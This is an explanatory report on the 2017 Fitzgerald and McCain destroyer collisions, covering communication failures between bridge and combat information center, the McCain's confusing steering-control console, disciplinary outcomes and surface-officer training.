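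Fort testified that until then, people in the CIC had thought of it as "a quiet night", with four or five tracks and nothing within 10,000 yards. Stars and Stripes reported that recorded data presented at the hearing showed the Crystal had been tracking 25 to 30 ships in the same waters. Fort counted 13 ships that came close enough to the Fitzgerald that the CIC was required to track them. LaGrone puts the number of contacts on the bridge's radar at almost 200. Many of those may have been distant ships, small boats or false echoes, but even a small fraction of them would have contradicted the CIC's impression of a quiet night.

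Combs, the TAO, had little to attend to besides surface traffic. Captain Bud Weeks, a retired officer who taught at the Navy's surface warfare school, testified that a TAO with no air or submarine threat "can truly focus on the surface picture." The system recorded 13 actions on Combs's console during the watch, the last at about 0017, an hour and 13 minutes before the collision. That was before the four ships passed at 1,500 yards and before the destroyer crossed another ship's bow at 650 yards.

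Fort concluded that she had most likely spent the watch on paperwork for her department, because he found a large pile of it near her seat after the violent collision. Nobody he interviewed could remember what she had been doing. The console record is better evidence. Defense News reports that she did not select a single track all night, which makes it very unlikely that she was examining the ships on her displays, though it doesn't establish that she was reading paperwork.

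The people under her did not make up for it. Woodley and the CIC watch supervisor each took a ten-minute bathroom break during the last half hour. According to the Fort report, the CIC watch officer and the watch supervisor did nothing for the ship's safety except record its position every 15 minutes. The surface watch supervisor was working hard, but he had only a few tracks to work on.

### Why the two teams have to compare

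Two teams on a destroyer watch for other ships, using separate radars, so that one can catch what the other misses. Suppose, for illustration, that each team misses one dangerous ship in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated and both report everything to the OOD, she misses a dangerous ship only when both teams do, which is one time in a hundred. If the CIC tells her nothing, she misses one in ten, however good the CIC's radar is. The real benefit of having two teams is smaller, because their mistakes are partly related. On the Fitzgerald, both teams were tired and understood radar poorly.

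Comparing results can also expose a mistake that neither team would have found alone. The OOD had mixed up two of the three ships to starboard. If someone in the CIC had read her each ship's name and closest point of approach (CPA), one would not have matched her plot. A mismatch gives both teams a reason to check again while there is still time, though it doesn't show which team is wrong.

A former captain writing in Hudson Institute's *How Could This Happen* had a display of nearby ships installed beside his bed. When the bridge called to report a ship, he checked the report against the display himself. The two matched "virtually all the time", but the check took seconds and helped on the rare occasions when they differed.

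Silence from the CIC is harder to interpret than a report. It can mean that the team has looked and found nothing dangerous, or that the team cannot see. Suppose an OOD thinks there is an even chance that some nearby ship is a danger, and that her CIC reports nine dangerous ships in ten. If she hears nothing, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percent. If the CIC is reporting no ships at all, hearing nothing tells her nothing, and the chance is still 50 percent. The silence sounds the same to her in both cases. An OOD who is used to a competent CIC will naturally take it as an all-clear.

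Coppock probably did not take it that way, since she did not trust the CIC. More likely, the people in the CIC misread the silence from the bridge. They already believed the night was quiet, and no call from the bridge contradicted them. The prosecutor at the hearing argued that the quiet should have alarmed Combs, because the ship was in congested waters and she was neither seeing ships on her displays nor hearing about them. Lieutenant Commander Ritarsha Furqan, a former officer of the ship who testified for the defense, described Combs as quiet but effective, yet conceded that the lack of contact with the bridge was surprising.

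Routine reports would have avoided the ambiguity. If the CIC tells the bridge "nothing within five miles" every few minutes and is wrong, an officer of the deck who can see ships' lights out of the window will recognize the error at once.

An early conversation between the bridge and the CIC might have helped prevent the collision. The CIC did not have the Crystal on radar, so if the OOD had asked about it, the CIC would at first have answered that nothing was there. Even that answer would have been useful early in the watch. The best opportunity came at 0034, when she called the captain about four ships that the watch did not have on radar. If she had also called the CIC, Woodley would have had almost an hour to find out why his screen did not show them. A first call at 0125 would probably have been too late for that.

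The Comprehensive Review and the NTSB both listed poor coordination between the bridge and the combat information center as only a contributing factor, while Fort listed it among his main causes.

### Distrust, and calls nobody made

Coppock pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty the day before the hearing for the CIC officers. She admitted that she should have talked to the CIC and explained that she "had low confidence" in some of the people on watch there. Fort testified that Coppock had named Woodley as someone who had given her poor information before.

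Woodley's shipmates disagreed about whether he deserved this criticism. Half a dozen faulted his performance when Fort interviewed them. Four defense witnesses called him professional and engaged, and the surface watch supervisor, who sat with him that night, described him as vigilant. The defense also objected that Fort's interviews survived only as summaries, which the sailors had never checked. That is a reasonable objection to the criticism of Woodley, but it has less force against the finding that Coppock distrusted the CIC, because she admitted this in court, though as part of a plea agreement.

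Her distrust was also a poor reason for silence. If she doubted the CIC's information, she had more need to question it, and she could have asked for its contacts without relying on them. Asking may have been harder because Woodley and Combs were both senior to her.

LaGrone reports that the executive officer, Commander Sean Babbitt, told Coast Guard investigators that he did not completely trust Coppock, that this bridge team was not the ship's strongest, and that he had put Woodley in the CIC to back it up. But Coppock, the OOD, would not consult Woodley, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Babbitt knew this. If he did not, the arrangement would have looked sensible on the watch bill.

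Distrust on the Fitzgerald went well beyond these officers. Another junior officer told Fort's team that "she could not trust the person next to her." Crew surveys in 2016 and early 2017 contained similar complaints, along with many about communication between the ranks. Shu said he had discussed the first survey with the squadron that supervised the ship, but that the schedule kept him from discussing the second. He decided not to hold group discussions with the crew about the 2017 results.

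Failing to call the captain was also a habit. Watchstanders admitted to Fort that they knew of other times when nobody had called him even though a ship had come close enough to require it. In one case, in poor visibility, a team at the end of its watch had failed to identify an approaching ship. The OOD who was taking over steered out of its way and never told the captain. Fort described violations of the captain's orders as "almost routine".

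Members of the bridge team also had trouble sharing information with each other. The U.S. Navy's collision report found that several times a watchstander noticed someone else's mistake but did not press the point. The junior officer of the deck came closest by recommending that the ship slow down, but no one took the disagreement to the captain.

### The near-collision in May

Five weeks earlier, on 10 May 2017, the Fitzgerald had a similar scare near Sasebo, Japan. According to the Fort report, a junior officer on the bridge "became confused by the surface contact picture" and called Shu, who was still captain. Shu came up, chose a course to pass behind a merchant ship, and left. As the Fitzgerald cleared that ship's stern, the officer discovered a second ship on the far side, sounded five short blasts and ordered the engines full astern.

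Fort called this a near-collision. He thought that if Shu and Benson, who was then the executive officer, had studied it, they might have found the same weaknesses he found after seven people died. The Navy's public report also says that the ship's leaders made no effort to find the causes.

Shu told Navy Times that the incident was not a near-collision. He was on the ladder down to his cabin when he heard the blasts and felt the ship back up, and he ran back up to find another vessel behind the one they had just avoided. He could not recall how close it came. He thought the bridge team had reacted appropriately, and they assured him afterward that they had been well aware of the ships around them.

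His account and Fort's agree on almost all the facts. Shu is right that the team reacted well, and Fort wrote already knowing what happened in June. But a team with a good picture of nearby ships doesn't usually need to reverse its engines when one of them comes into view. Whatever the distance was, the officer had failed to account for one ship among several close together, and the OOD made much the same mistake in June. One difference is that in May someone called the captain, and he came to the bridge.

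### The same failure on other ships

The cruiser Lake Champlain hit a South Korean fishing boat, the Nam Yang 502, the day before the scare near Sasebo. Conditions were much easier than the Fitzgerald's. The day was clear, the Sea of Japan was fairly calm, and the fishing boat had held a constant course and speed for over an hour. The cruiser's captain had flown to a meeting on the aircraft carrier it was escorting, and its executive officer was in her cabin.

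According to the Comprehensive Review, the cruiser's lookouts had seen the boat, and the crew had picked it up on both radar and AIS, though only intermittently. The carrier had also picked it up, and the two ships were sharing the track over a data link. But Navy Times' *Navy cites another failure of the basics in Lake Champlain collision* (2017) reports that the cruiser held no radar track on the boat for the last sixteen minutes. The bridge and the CIC did not agree on what was around them or on whether the next maneuver was safe. At 1145 the cruiser reversed course in front of the fishing boat. At 1150 the OOD ordered full right rudder, then full left instead, much as Coppock would do five weeks later. The boat struck the cruiser's side a minute afterward, causing fairly minor damage.

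Nobody told the USS Lake Champlain's executive officer what was happening, according to *Navy blames poor training, leadership for USS Lake Champlain collision* (Hlavac, 2017). The Lake Champlain's crew did try to warn the fishing boat by radio and whistle, but the boat's radio was not working properly. The Fitzgerald's crew never tried to warn the Crystal by either means.

The Lake Champlain's collision was more purely a failure of communication than the Fitzgerald's. People aboard the Lake Champlain had already detected the ship they were about to hit, while the Fitzgerald's CIC had no track of the Crystal to pass on. Better radar operation would have helped both crews, but the Lake Champlain might have avoided its collision if those people had passed on what they knew.

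The Comprehensive Review found the same pattern on the McCain and on the cruiser Antietam, which damaged its propellers on the bottom of Tokyo Bay. In all four accidents, CIC watchstanders failed to advise the OOD, and nobody on the bridge asked them for information. But the Review examined only ships that had had accidents. It did not count how often bridge and CIC teams on other ships went a whole watch without talking and had no accident. If that was common, the silence does less to explain these collisions, but it is a more serious problem for the fleet.

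### The Crystal's share

The Crystal's crew were also at fault. Fort blamed the second officer for poor seamanship, and the NTSB faulted the ship's watch officer for detecting the destroyer late and doing too little once in doubt. The Crystal's captain, however, reported soon after the collision that the destroyer had failed to respond to warning signals or take evasive action, according to MarineLink (2017).

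The Navy found that neither ship had sounded the danger signal or tried the radio. The two accounts might both be true if the Crystal signaled with a light and not its whistle, but a warning that the destroyer's crew could easily miss would not have been enough. The Crystal was right to hold its course at first. It had to act once the Fitzgerald clearly was not going to turn, but it waited until about the last minute.

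### What happened to the officers

In January 2018 the Navy charged Benson, Combs, Woodley and Coppock with negligent homicide and other offenses. In June it dropped the homicide charges against Benson, Combs and Woodley, and all other charges against Woodley, according to USNI News' *Navy Drops Homicide Charges USS Fitzgerald Commander Junior Officers* (2018). No case reached a contested trial.

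| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Benson | Captain | Lost his command and received nonjudicial punishment; the Navy dropped the remaining charges and censured him in April 2019 |
| Babbitt | Executive officer | Lost his post and received a punitive letter of reprimand |
| Coppock | OOD | Pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in May 2018; received a reprimand and lost part of her pay for three months |
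| Combs | TAO | Lost her post and received nonjudicial punishment; the Navy dropped the remaining charges and censured her in April 2019 |
| Woodley | SUWC | A board of inquiry found "no basis" in March 2019 for removing him from the Navy |

The sources disagree about Coppock's pay. CBS News' *USS Fitzgerald officer pleads guilty in deadly collision* (2018) reported that she would receive half her pay for three months, while the U.S. Navy's list of court-martial results gives the forfeiture as two-thirds. The official list is more likely to be right.

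The cases against Benson and Combs collapsed partly because of how the Navy had handled them. Admiral James Caldwell, who oversaw discipline for both collisions, sent Combs to trial although her hearing officer had recommended a board of inquiry. In January 2019 a military judge disqualified Caldwell from Benson's case. The judge found that Caldwell's questions in related proceedings showed he already considered Benson directly responsible, according to USNI News' *Navy Set to Drop All Criminal Charges Against Fitzgerald CO, Junior Officer* (2019). Three months later the Navy told the dead sailors' families that "legal reasons" impeded the prosecution of either officer. The letters of censure publicly reprimanded both but had no legal force. Benson disputed his in a written rebuttal and was due to retire as a commander in December 2019, according to USNI News' *Cmdr. Bryce Benson*.

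Neither the dropped charges nor the censures established whether they had committed a crime. Benson's lawyer pointed out that the process "never included a trial of the facts." No court therefore decided whether a TAO who fails to speak to the bridge for three and a half hours is criminally negligent.

### Individuals or the Navy

Hudson Institute's *What We Learned from the Navy's Collision Inquiries* puts the OOD's "gross professional failures" first and treats the lack of communication and the state of the equipment as additional factors. David Larter of Defense News also holds the people on watch responsible, including those in the CIC.

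The defense lawyers blamed the Navy for sending an unready ship to sea. Furqan testified that problems serious enough to keep a ship in port in the United States were not "showstoppers" in the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific. She had warned her captain that the ship was not ready, and he answered that his superiors knew. Combs's lawyer told NPR that Combs was not responsible for a pace of operations that undercut staffing and training, according to KPBS (2019). Woodley's lawyer argued that Woodley and Combs "were functioning as the Fitzgerald functions" and happened to be on watch when the collision occurred.

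These arguments are strong on repairs and training, which junior officers could not arrange for themselves, but much weaker on communication. Either team could have called the other at any time during the watch, without spare parts or permission. Exhaustion may explain some dullness late at night, but it hardly explains why neither team called the other for three and a half hours.

The Fitzgerald's leaders, however, did little about surveys reporting distrust and communication problems, or about the scare near Sasebo. Three other ships with different crews also had accidents that year in which the bridge and the CIC failed to work together, so negligence by the people on watch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Punishing Coppock and Combs for what they failed to do that night could be fair and still not make the next OOD any more likely to call the CIC.

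## The transfer of steering and thrust control on the McCain

Unlike the Fitzgerald's crew, who could steer their ship but did not know what was around it, the McCain's crew lost track of how a computerized control system, installed the year before, had divided control among its stations. The rudder and engines worked the whole time, but for more than two minutes in the Singapore Strait, nobody on the bridge knew which station controlled the rudder, and the ship turned across the path of a tanker it was overtaking.

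### Stations, modes and linked throttles

The Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS) replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with touch screens and combined radar and chart information on the same system. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica using a confidential Navy report and interviews, write that the Navy first hired Northrop Grumman to build the system in 2008. In 2016 the McCain became the first ship in the Seventh Fleet to receive it. Part of the system's appeal was that it would let as few as three people run a destroyer's bridge.

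A sailor can steer the McCain from five places, according to Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau: the helm, the lee helm beside it, two other stations on the bridge, and after steering. In difficult waters, a sailor at the lee helm takes over speed control so that the helmsman can concentrate on the rudder. Crews rarely steer from the lee helm.

How control moves between stations depends on the steering mode. In computer-assisted manual mode, the usual one, the steering computer carries out orders from a wheel or a screen. To transfer control, the sailor giving it up and the sailor receiving it must both press a button. In backup manual mode, orders go from the wheel through analog circuits and bypass the computer, and any other station can take control without the helmsman's agreement. This makes military sense because, if an attack destroys the bridge, sailors at the stern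 need to take the rudder without waiting for a response.

The McCain has two propeller shafts, port and starboard, each with its own throttle. When the throttles are "ganged", or linked, moving one moves both. Otherwise, a sailor can slow one shaft and leave the other running fast, which turns the ship toward the slower side. Moving speed control to another station takes two steps, one for each shaft, and unlinks the throttles. The sailor at the new station has to link them again by checking a small box on the screen.

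Sailors could easily have been unaware of that last step. ProPublica journalists built a replica of the console for *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, using the Navy's technical manual, photographs and interviews. They found that the manual did not mention the linking button and did not fully describe how to divide steering and speed between two stations in backup mode.

### Why the ship was in backup manual

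Commander Alfredo Sanchez, the captain, chose backup manual mode because he did not trust the normal mode. Miller and colleagues report that IBNS raised 63 alerts in August 2017, most of them about steering, and that most were cleared quickly. In January the system had been crashing when it tried to combine radar images with the navigation computer. Technicians could not reproduce the fault but told Sanchez that the potential for such failures was "inherent". The ship had no technician with specialized training on the system, because the Navy had waived the requirement, and the executive officer said the usual remedy was to reboot it. The McCain was on its way to Singapore partly so that programmers could check the system.

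Sanchez had discussed the system with two other captains in Japan, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. At about 0436, after another false alarm, he ordered the steering switched from automatic control to backup manual. "I'm a dinosaur, maybe, but that's why I do it," he told investigators.

The captain had watched the computer raise dozens of false steering alarms, so it was reasonable for him to want a simpler connection between the wheel and the rudder. But the simpler mode lacked the two-person transfer, which created a risk he probably did not know about. It is not clear that anyone had told him, and the manual aboard was three years out of date.

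He also delayed setting the sea and anchor detail, the larger and more specialized team that the Navy uses in narrow channels. The executive officer and the navigator had recommended 0500, but he chose 0600 so that the crew could rest longer and work on deck in daylight. The delay affected who was at the controls. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, a fully prepared ship would have had a master helmsman steering and a qualified engineering lee helmsman on the throttles. At 0519, Dakota Bordeaux was at the helm. He had joined the Navy six months earlier, had steered the ship alone only six times, and had taken over so that the regular helmsman could eat.

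### How the steering moved

The ship was making 20 knots on a course of 230 degrees, and Bordeaux was using one to four degrees of right rudder to counter a current. Sanchez saw that Bordeaux was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at once, and ordered the two jobs split. Nobody had raised that possibility at the navigation briefing the day before, and Bordeaux could remember doing it only once or twice.

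At 0520:39 steering control moved to the lee helm. The captain had ordered only speed control moved, and no supervisor had given any order about the steering. The rudder went to its center position. The ship had needed right rudder to stay on course, so it began to drift left.

The screens at both stations showed which station had control, but in a small box of green text only slightly larger than the type in an ordinary letter. Neither man noticed. Bordeaux turned his wheel a little to each side, felt no response, and called out that he had lost steering. His belief was reasonable, because the ship's steering alarms had been going off all month. The lee helmsman, who had come from the cruiser Antietam, which had different controls, believed he was receiving only the throttles.

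Investigators never established exactly how the transfer happened. Bordeaux, the lee helmsman and a third sailor all denied touching anything that could have caused it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded, in findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of steering unintentionally. The Navy and the NTSB ruled out a malfunction because the system's digital logs showed no error.

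The logs used to clear the suspect system came from the system itself, which makes them weaker evidence, but the ship's movements match them closely. The logs do not show whether a sailor pressed something on purpose or brushed it by accident. A former Navy technician told ProPublica that technicians sometimes disabled the touch screens because accidental taps were moving the rudder. An accidental touch would fit both the logs and the three denials.

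According to the Navy's timeline, the lee helm took the steering in computer-assisted mode, although the helm had been in backup manual. This was probably because backup manual needs a wheel, and Singapore's investigators list wheels only at the helm and in after steering. The two-person safeguard would then have been off when the steering left the helm and on again once it reached the lee helm, which may have made the mistake harder to undo.

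Bordeaux could still have recovered control quickly by pressing a large red button at the helm, which overrides every other station and brings control back to the helm. The NTSB found that pressing it when steering seemed to fail would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. Many of the crew, however, believed the button sent control to the stern.

### The throttles and the turn

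The boatswain's mate of the watch was transferring speed control to the lee helm when Bordeaux called out. He transferred control of the port shaft at 0520:47. Before he could transfer the starboard shaft, he was told to announce the emergency over the ship's loudspeakers, which delayed the starboard transfer until 77 seconds after the port one.

Meanwhile, the bridge team treated the problem as a mechanical failure. The conning officer ordered a switch to the standby steering units, the machinery that moves the rudders. Sailors made the switch within about 15 seconds, but it changed nothing because the machinery had not failed. Others called for sailors to man after steering. The ship had no complete list of who was supposed to go there, and the first person arrived at 0521:55. The crew also switched on two red lights, one above the other, to signal that the ship could not maneuver.

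At 0522:04 control of the starboard shaft finally moved to the lee helm. A second later the captain ordered 10 knots. The lee helmsman moved the throttle on his screen and slowed only the port shaft, though he believed he was slowing the ship. He remembered checking the box that links the throttles, but the Navy and the NTSB concluded from the data that the shafts kept running separately.

The U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review gives a slightly different explanation, that the lee helmsman controlled only the port shaft when he obeyed the order. According to the Navy's own second-by-second timeline, he had just received control of both shafts. The difference matters for anyone redesigning the console because, if the timeline is right, he had all the control he needed, but the screen didn't make it obvious to him that the throttles were unlinked.

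The figures in the table come from the U.S. Navy's timeline. An order of 87 revolutions a minute corresponds to about 20 knots.

| Time | Course | Speed (knots) | Turn to port (degrees per second) | Station with steering | Ordered shaft speed, port / starboard (rpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0521:00 | 228.7° | 18.6 | 0.26 | Lee helm | 87 / 87 |
| 0522:00 | 216.3° | 18.4 | 0.20 | Lee helm | 87 / 87 |
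| 0522:40 | 204.4° | 16.6 | 0.41 | Lee helm | 44 / 87 |
| 0523:06 | 192° | 15.6 | 0.50 | After steering | 32 / 87 |
| 0523:24 | 182.8° | 13.8 | 0.54 | Helm | Matched |
| 0523:44 | 177° | 11.8 | 0.04 | After steering | Matched |

The centered rudder alone turned the ship at about a fifth of a degree per second, and the mismatched shafts more than doubled that rate. The captain could not understand why the ship was swinging left when the indicator correctly showed the rudder at zero. The executive officer noticed that the ship was not slowing as it should and told him, which was the closest anyone came to identifying the problem. The captain then ordered 5 knots, and the lee helmsman slowed the port shaft further. Both senior officers were thinking about the steering, which had often given trouble before, and nobody was checking what the lee helmsman had done with the throttles.

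A rough calculation suggests that the McCain would have passed ahead of the tanker, the Alnic MC, if it had kept its speed and its original slow turn. At 0521 the tanker was 582 yards away off the port bow, making 9.6 knots. The McCain would have crossed the tanker's track at about 0523:45 and, allowing for the length of both ships, cleared its bow by about 200 yards. (As a check, the same method with the McCain's actual speeds and courses puts the ships about 350 yards apart at 0523, when the Navy recorded 368.) Slowing down was a natural response for a captain who believed he could not steer, but together with the sharper turn it kept his ship in front of the tanker. The calculation is too crude to separate the effect of slowing down from that of the sharper turn.

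### The last minute

At 0523:01 a sailor in after steering pressed the red button there and took control of the steering. No one had knowingly controlled it for the previous 2 minutes and 22 seconds. On the bridge, another sailor heard the order to send control aft and pressed the red button at the helm, thinking this would help, but this returned control to the helm at 0523:16. Following a hurried discussion, the after steering station took control again at 0523:27.

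The Comprehensive Review counts four inadvertent transfers in the two minutes before the collision. The Navy's timeline also lists four times when a station took control of steering, but they span 2 minutes and 48 seconds, and it labels the last one the fifth. The last three occurred within a 26-second span.

When after steering took control for the last time, the rudder order became 33 degrees left, toward the tanker. According to the Navy, the helmsman there took control without checking his console, which showed 33 degrees left. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau attributes that reading to a control test. Sailors at after steering had swung the rudder to port to confirm that they had control, and did not return it to center before changing from backup manual to computer-assisted mode. The two accounts are compatible, and the test would have been sensible in less crowded water.

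The crew held left rudder only briefly before applying 15 degrees of right rudder and finally matching the throttles. By 0523:44 the McCain was nearly steady on its course, but the Alnic's bow struck it at 0523:58. The ship turned only about six degrees to port in the 20 seconds around the mistaken left rudder, compared with 33 degrees during the 77 seconds of mismatched shafts. Those 20 seconds still mattered because, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the NTSB concluded that the bridge team could have avoided the collision as late as half a minute before it happened.

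Until the destroyer slowed, the tanker's master was right, by the calculation above, to expect it to pass safely ahead. The Alnic's recorder shows that he called the McCain at about 0521 on channel 20, which he was monitoring for the harbor pilots, and got no recorded reply. The Navy, however, wrote that neither ship tried to reach the other by bridge-to-bridge radio. Singapore's investigators put another mariner through the same events in a simulator. He also chose to slow instead of turning, but he ordered full astern, while the real master had ordered only half ahead. The NTSB was more lenient than Singapore, finding that the master could not reasonably have recognized the danger in time and that a fully manned bridge would probably not have helped him.

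### The McCain's combat information center

The public record contains little about the McCain's combat information center (CIC). The Comprehensive Review's summary of the collision addresses the CIC's failings in a single sentence, which also covers the bridge. The Navy's timeline does not describe what the CIC team saw on their displays or what, if anything, they advised.

At about 0436, as the McCain went into backup manual, the people tracking contacts on the SPS-67 radar turned off automatic tracking and began tracking by hand, as the Fitzgerald's team had done. The timeline does not give their reason. The radar picked up the Alnic at about 0454, within eight nautical miles, in a group of ships going the same way. The watchstanders did not discuss how to maneuver around them. According to Singapore's investigators, the ship's data recorder never showed the Alnic as an acquired target.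 At about 0520, supervisors reported that the Automatic Identification System (AIS) display was so cluttered that it was "useless".

The only recorded exchange between the CIC and the bridge came at about 0523, when a lookout on the bridge reported to the CIC that the ship was being drawn toward the Alnic. The CIC acknowledged the report and relayed it back to the bridge. By then the ships were less than 400 yards apart.

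The CIC could not have sorted out the steering, and three minutes left little time to help in any other way, but it might have helped earlier. Between 0500 and 0524, the McCain overtook several ships, passing as close as 600 yards at speeds up to 20 knots. Nobody could have predicted the steering transfer, but a team responsible for closest points of approach could have pointed out that the ship had almost no room for a problem. It is unknown whether the McCain's CIC did so.

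### A console that made mistakes easy

The Comprehensive Review found no causal link between equipment condition and any of the four accidents of 2017, but its chapter on bridge equipment harshly criticizes the equipment's design. The U.S. Navy's reviewers interviewed sailors who used the console and found that most worked it with a trackball and buttons because they considered the touch screen unusable for the throttles. The part of the display that showed faults was also crowded and hard to read, and faults appeared so often that operators began to ignore them.

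The Review also cites the Integrated Bridge System, an earlier version of IBNS. Eight of the first 12 ships fitted with it intermittently lost throttle control when they changed speed quickly. The fault was in how the network handled messages between stations, and the Navy took nine months to fix it across the fleet. There is no evidence that this fault affected the McCain, but it shows that the Navy put safety-critical controls to sea without testing them enough to find a problem that most of the first ships reported immediately. If such testing was too expensive or slow, the Review says, the Navy should not have modernized the controls.

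The reviewers contrasted this with Boeing, which kept conventional controls in the 777 when it introduced electronic flight controls and worked to make them feel the same to pilots. Civilian ships and the Navy's own supply ships also kept familiar levers and knobs. The Navy had human-factors specialists at its Dahlgren laboratory, but the leading experts there told the reviewers that they had not taken part in specific reviews of the bridge systems.

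The reviewers wrote that because the Navy is organized around fighting, its engineers design the CIC as one room and keep its equipment, layout and training consistent over the ship's life. On most ships, separate offices design and upgrade each part of the bridge, and nobody is responsible for how the parts work together. The contrast is probably real, but the reviewers overstated it, since good design had not protected the Fitzgerald's CIC from poor upkeep.

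The reviewers recommended putting one authority in charge of both the bridge and the combat information center. A master plan for the bridge might have revealed an odd feature of the McCain's console. Transferring control, which was meant to simplify the helmsman's job, also unlinked the engines.

### What each inquiry emphasized

The Navy's public report lists the crew's loss of awareness after mistakes with the controls, their failure to follow the rules of the road, and their poor knowledge of the steering and propulsion system. It attributes many of the decisions that led to the collision to the captain's poor judgment. It describes how backup manual mode let other stations take control of the steering, but does not criticize the design. In the covering memo, published in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), the Navy also faults the captain for disregarding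 his officers' advice about the sea and anchor detail.

The NTSB blamed the Navy's oversight. It also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, that the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and that training had not prepared the crew to do it. The NTSB also faulted the bridge team for changing the configuration of critical controls close to other ships and then failing to notice what they had done.

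Singapore's account focuses most closely on the mechanics of the transfer. It attributes the crew's mistakes to poor training and familiarization, and suggests that strict naval hierarchy may discourage sailors from stepping in. It explains the automatic unlinking of the throttles more clearly than the Navy's public report does, but does not call the design a cause.

The Navy and Singapore disagreed over the order to split the controls. The Navy called the result "an abnormal operating condition". Singapore's investigators considered it normal for a captain to divide the work in busy waters, and they faulted only how the crew carried it out. The Navy later adopted much the same view. After the collision, its engineers sent every destroyer new IBNS instructions, which warned that sailors could transfer control inadvertently or lose track of where it was. Miller and colleagues point out that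 the instructions also required captains to split the helm whenever they used the system, as Sanchez had done.

By then the Navy had removed Sanchez from command, and in January 2018 it announced charges against him, including homicide. He pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a letter of reprimand and forfeited $6,000 in pay. ProPublica presents the new instructions as evidence that the Navy punished its sailors for failing to master a flawed system. That is largely fair, though Sanchez's real mistake was when and how he split the helm. He did it without preparation, with an inexperienced helmsman and a tanker a few hundred yards away, after turning down a more skilled team.

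The NTSB's explanation is stronger than the Navy's because it accounts for why several people made different mistakes with the same console within three minutes. The Navy's confidential investigators had reached a similar conclusion, that nobody had clearly told crews about the system's "known vulnerabilities". The best argument for the Navy's emphasis is that other destroyers had used IBNS for years without a major accident. The Navy also judged that a collision would have been unlikely if Sanchez had set the sea and anchor detail in time. This is plausible, since an experienced helmsman might have noticed the green text, but a ship should not need its best helmsman to find out which station has control of the steering.

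In 2019 a Navy spokesman still attributed the collision to human error compounded by complacency and overconfidence, and said it had no single cause. Northrop Grumman defended its system, and the Navy chose the company to install the improved version.

### Back to physical throttles

In the fall of 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. The larger change was a plan to fit physical throttles to destroyers with IBNS, starting with the USS Ramage in the summer of 2020. Sailors had told the Navy in a survey that they overwhelmingly preferred physical controls, according to Task & Purpose. One reason, according to the NTSB's report, is that a sailor can see and feel the position of a lever, and can tell more easily whether both propellers are turning at the same speed.

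In December 2019 the Navy told ProPublica that it would put physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and refit 32 existing ones over the next seven years. On that schedule, the work should be nearly finished by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the Navy has kept to the schedule, because it does not appear to have published a count of the ships converted.

The work was still going on in 2023. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that sailors from the Fitzgerald, which did not have IBNS when it collided, trained on the new throttles in Philadelphia that May. The U.S. Navy has also developed its own control software, which it supports alongside IBNS and the older Integrated Bridge System. Owning the software may make faults easier to fix, but for now it leaves the fleet with several versions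 of the controls. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* still lists such differences among its lessons, because a sailor qualified on one version may not be safe on another.

Physical throttles address the mistake that did most to turn the McCain. Two levers at different heights would have been hard for the lee helmsman to miss, and the boatswain's mate could have seen them from behind him. Physical throttles would not have prevented the transfer of steering to the lee helm or helped Bordeaux understand what the red button did.

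## How watchstanders were trained, qualified and certified

The people on watch in both collisions held qualifications, which are formal approvals to stand a particular watch, and both crews held certifications in navigation, which approve a whole ship for a type of work. The U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review nonetheless concluded that the teams were not proficient, meaning that they could not do the work well in real conditions. They fell short because of how the Navy taught its watchstanders and what it asked them to show before approving them.

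### A new officer's first two years

In 2017, new surface warfare officers attended a nine-week course in Norfolk or San Diego before or shortly after joining their first ship. They spent 81 hours in class and 32 in a simulator on navigation and ship handling. In the simulator, they wore virtual-reality helmets and gave spoken orders to a computerized helmsman. The course also covered engineering, damage control, warfare and leadership.

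A Navy checklist, the Personnel Qualification Standards, sets out what someone must know and do before standing a watch. It covers basic knowledge, how the equipment works, and tasks to perform, such as mooring to a buoy. A nine-week course taught about half of the required knowledge because there was no time for more. Trainees learned the rest aboard ship from people who already held the qualification.

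A new officer's first major bridge watch is conning officer. The Comprehensive Review found that new officers arrived without the knowledge to do that job, and that how well they learned it depended on the ship, its captain and their shipmates.

Trainee officers had 18 months to earn the surface warfare qualification, which included qualifying as officer of the deck (OOD). In the same period they had to qualify in damage control, in maintenance management and as a watch officer in the combat information center (CIC). Practice was scarce because for ten years the Navy had been sending ships more trainees than the ships had jobs for, so that enough officers would remain to fill senior posts later. Trainees whose ships spent much of the 18 months in a shipyard had even fewer chances to practice.

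Under that deadline, trainees put qualifying ahead of becoming good at the work. Then, just as they were ready to build skill, they moved to a second ship. Captain Eyer, who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Navy split these early tours about twenty years ago to spread talent between its cruiser-destroyer force and its amphibious ships. He grants that officers gained broader experience, but points out that those qualified on the bridge and in the CIC were gone by their ship's next deployment.

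The Navy did not track how many days officers had spent at sea or how many watches they had stood, although merchant officers must document their sea time to qualify.

Officers who stayed in the Navy took a 27-week course before running a department on a ship. It prepared them to stand watch as tactical action officer (TAO), mainly by teaching combat. It included about 49 hours on navigation and ship handling and another 40 on managing a bridge team, but no simulated emergencies.

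### The years of the compact disks

New officers had once spent much longer in school. The table is based on the history of the Surface Warfare Officers School in an appendix to the Comprehensive Review.

| Period | Schooling for a new officer |
|---|---|
| 1975–2003 | 16 weeks |
| 2003–2008 | Compact disks to study aboard ship, then three weeks of school after about a year |
| 2008–2012 | A three-week introduction, then three more weeks after about a year |
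| 2012–2016 | Eight weeks, with four more before a second ship from 2014 |
| From 2016 | Nine weeks, with five more before a second ship |

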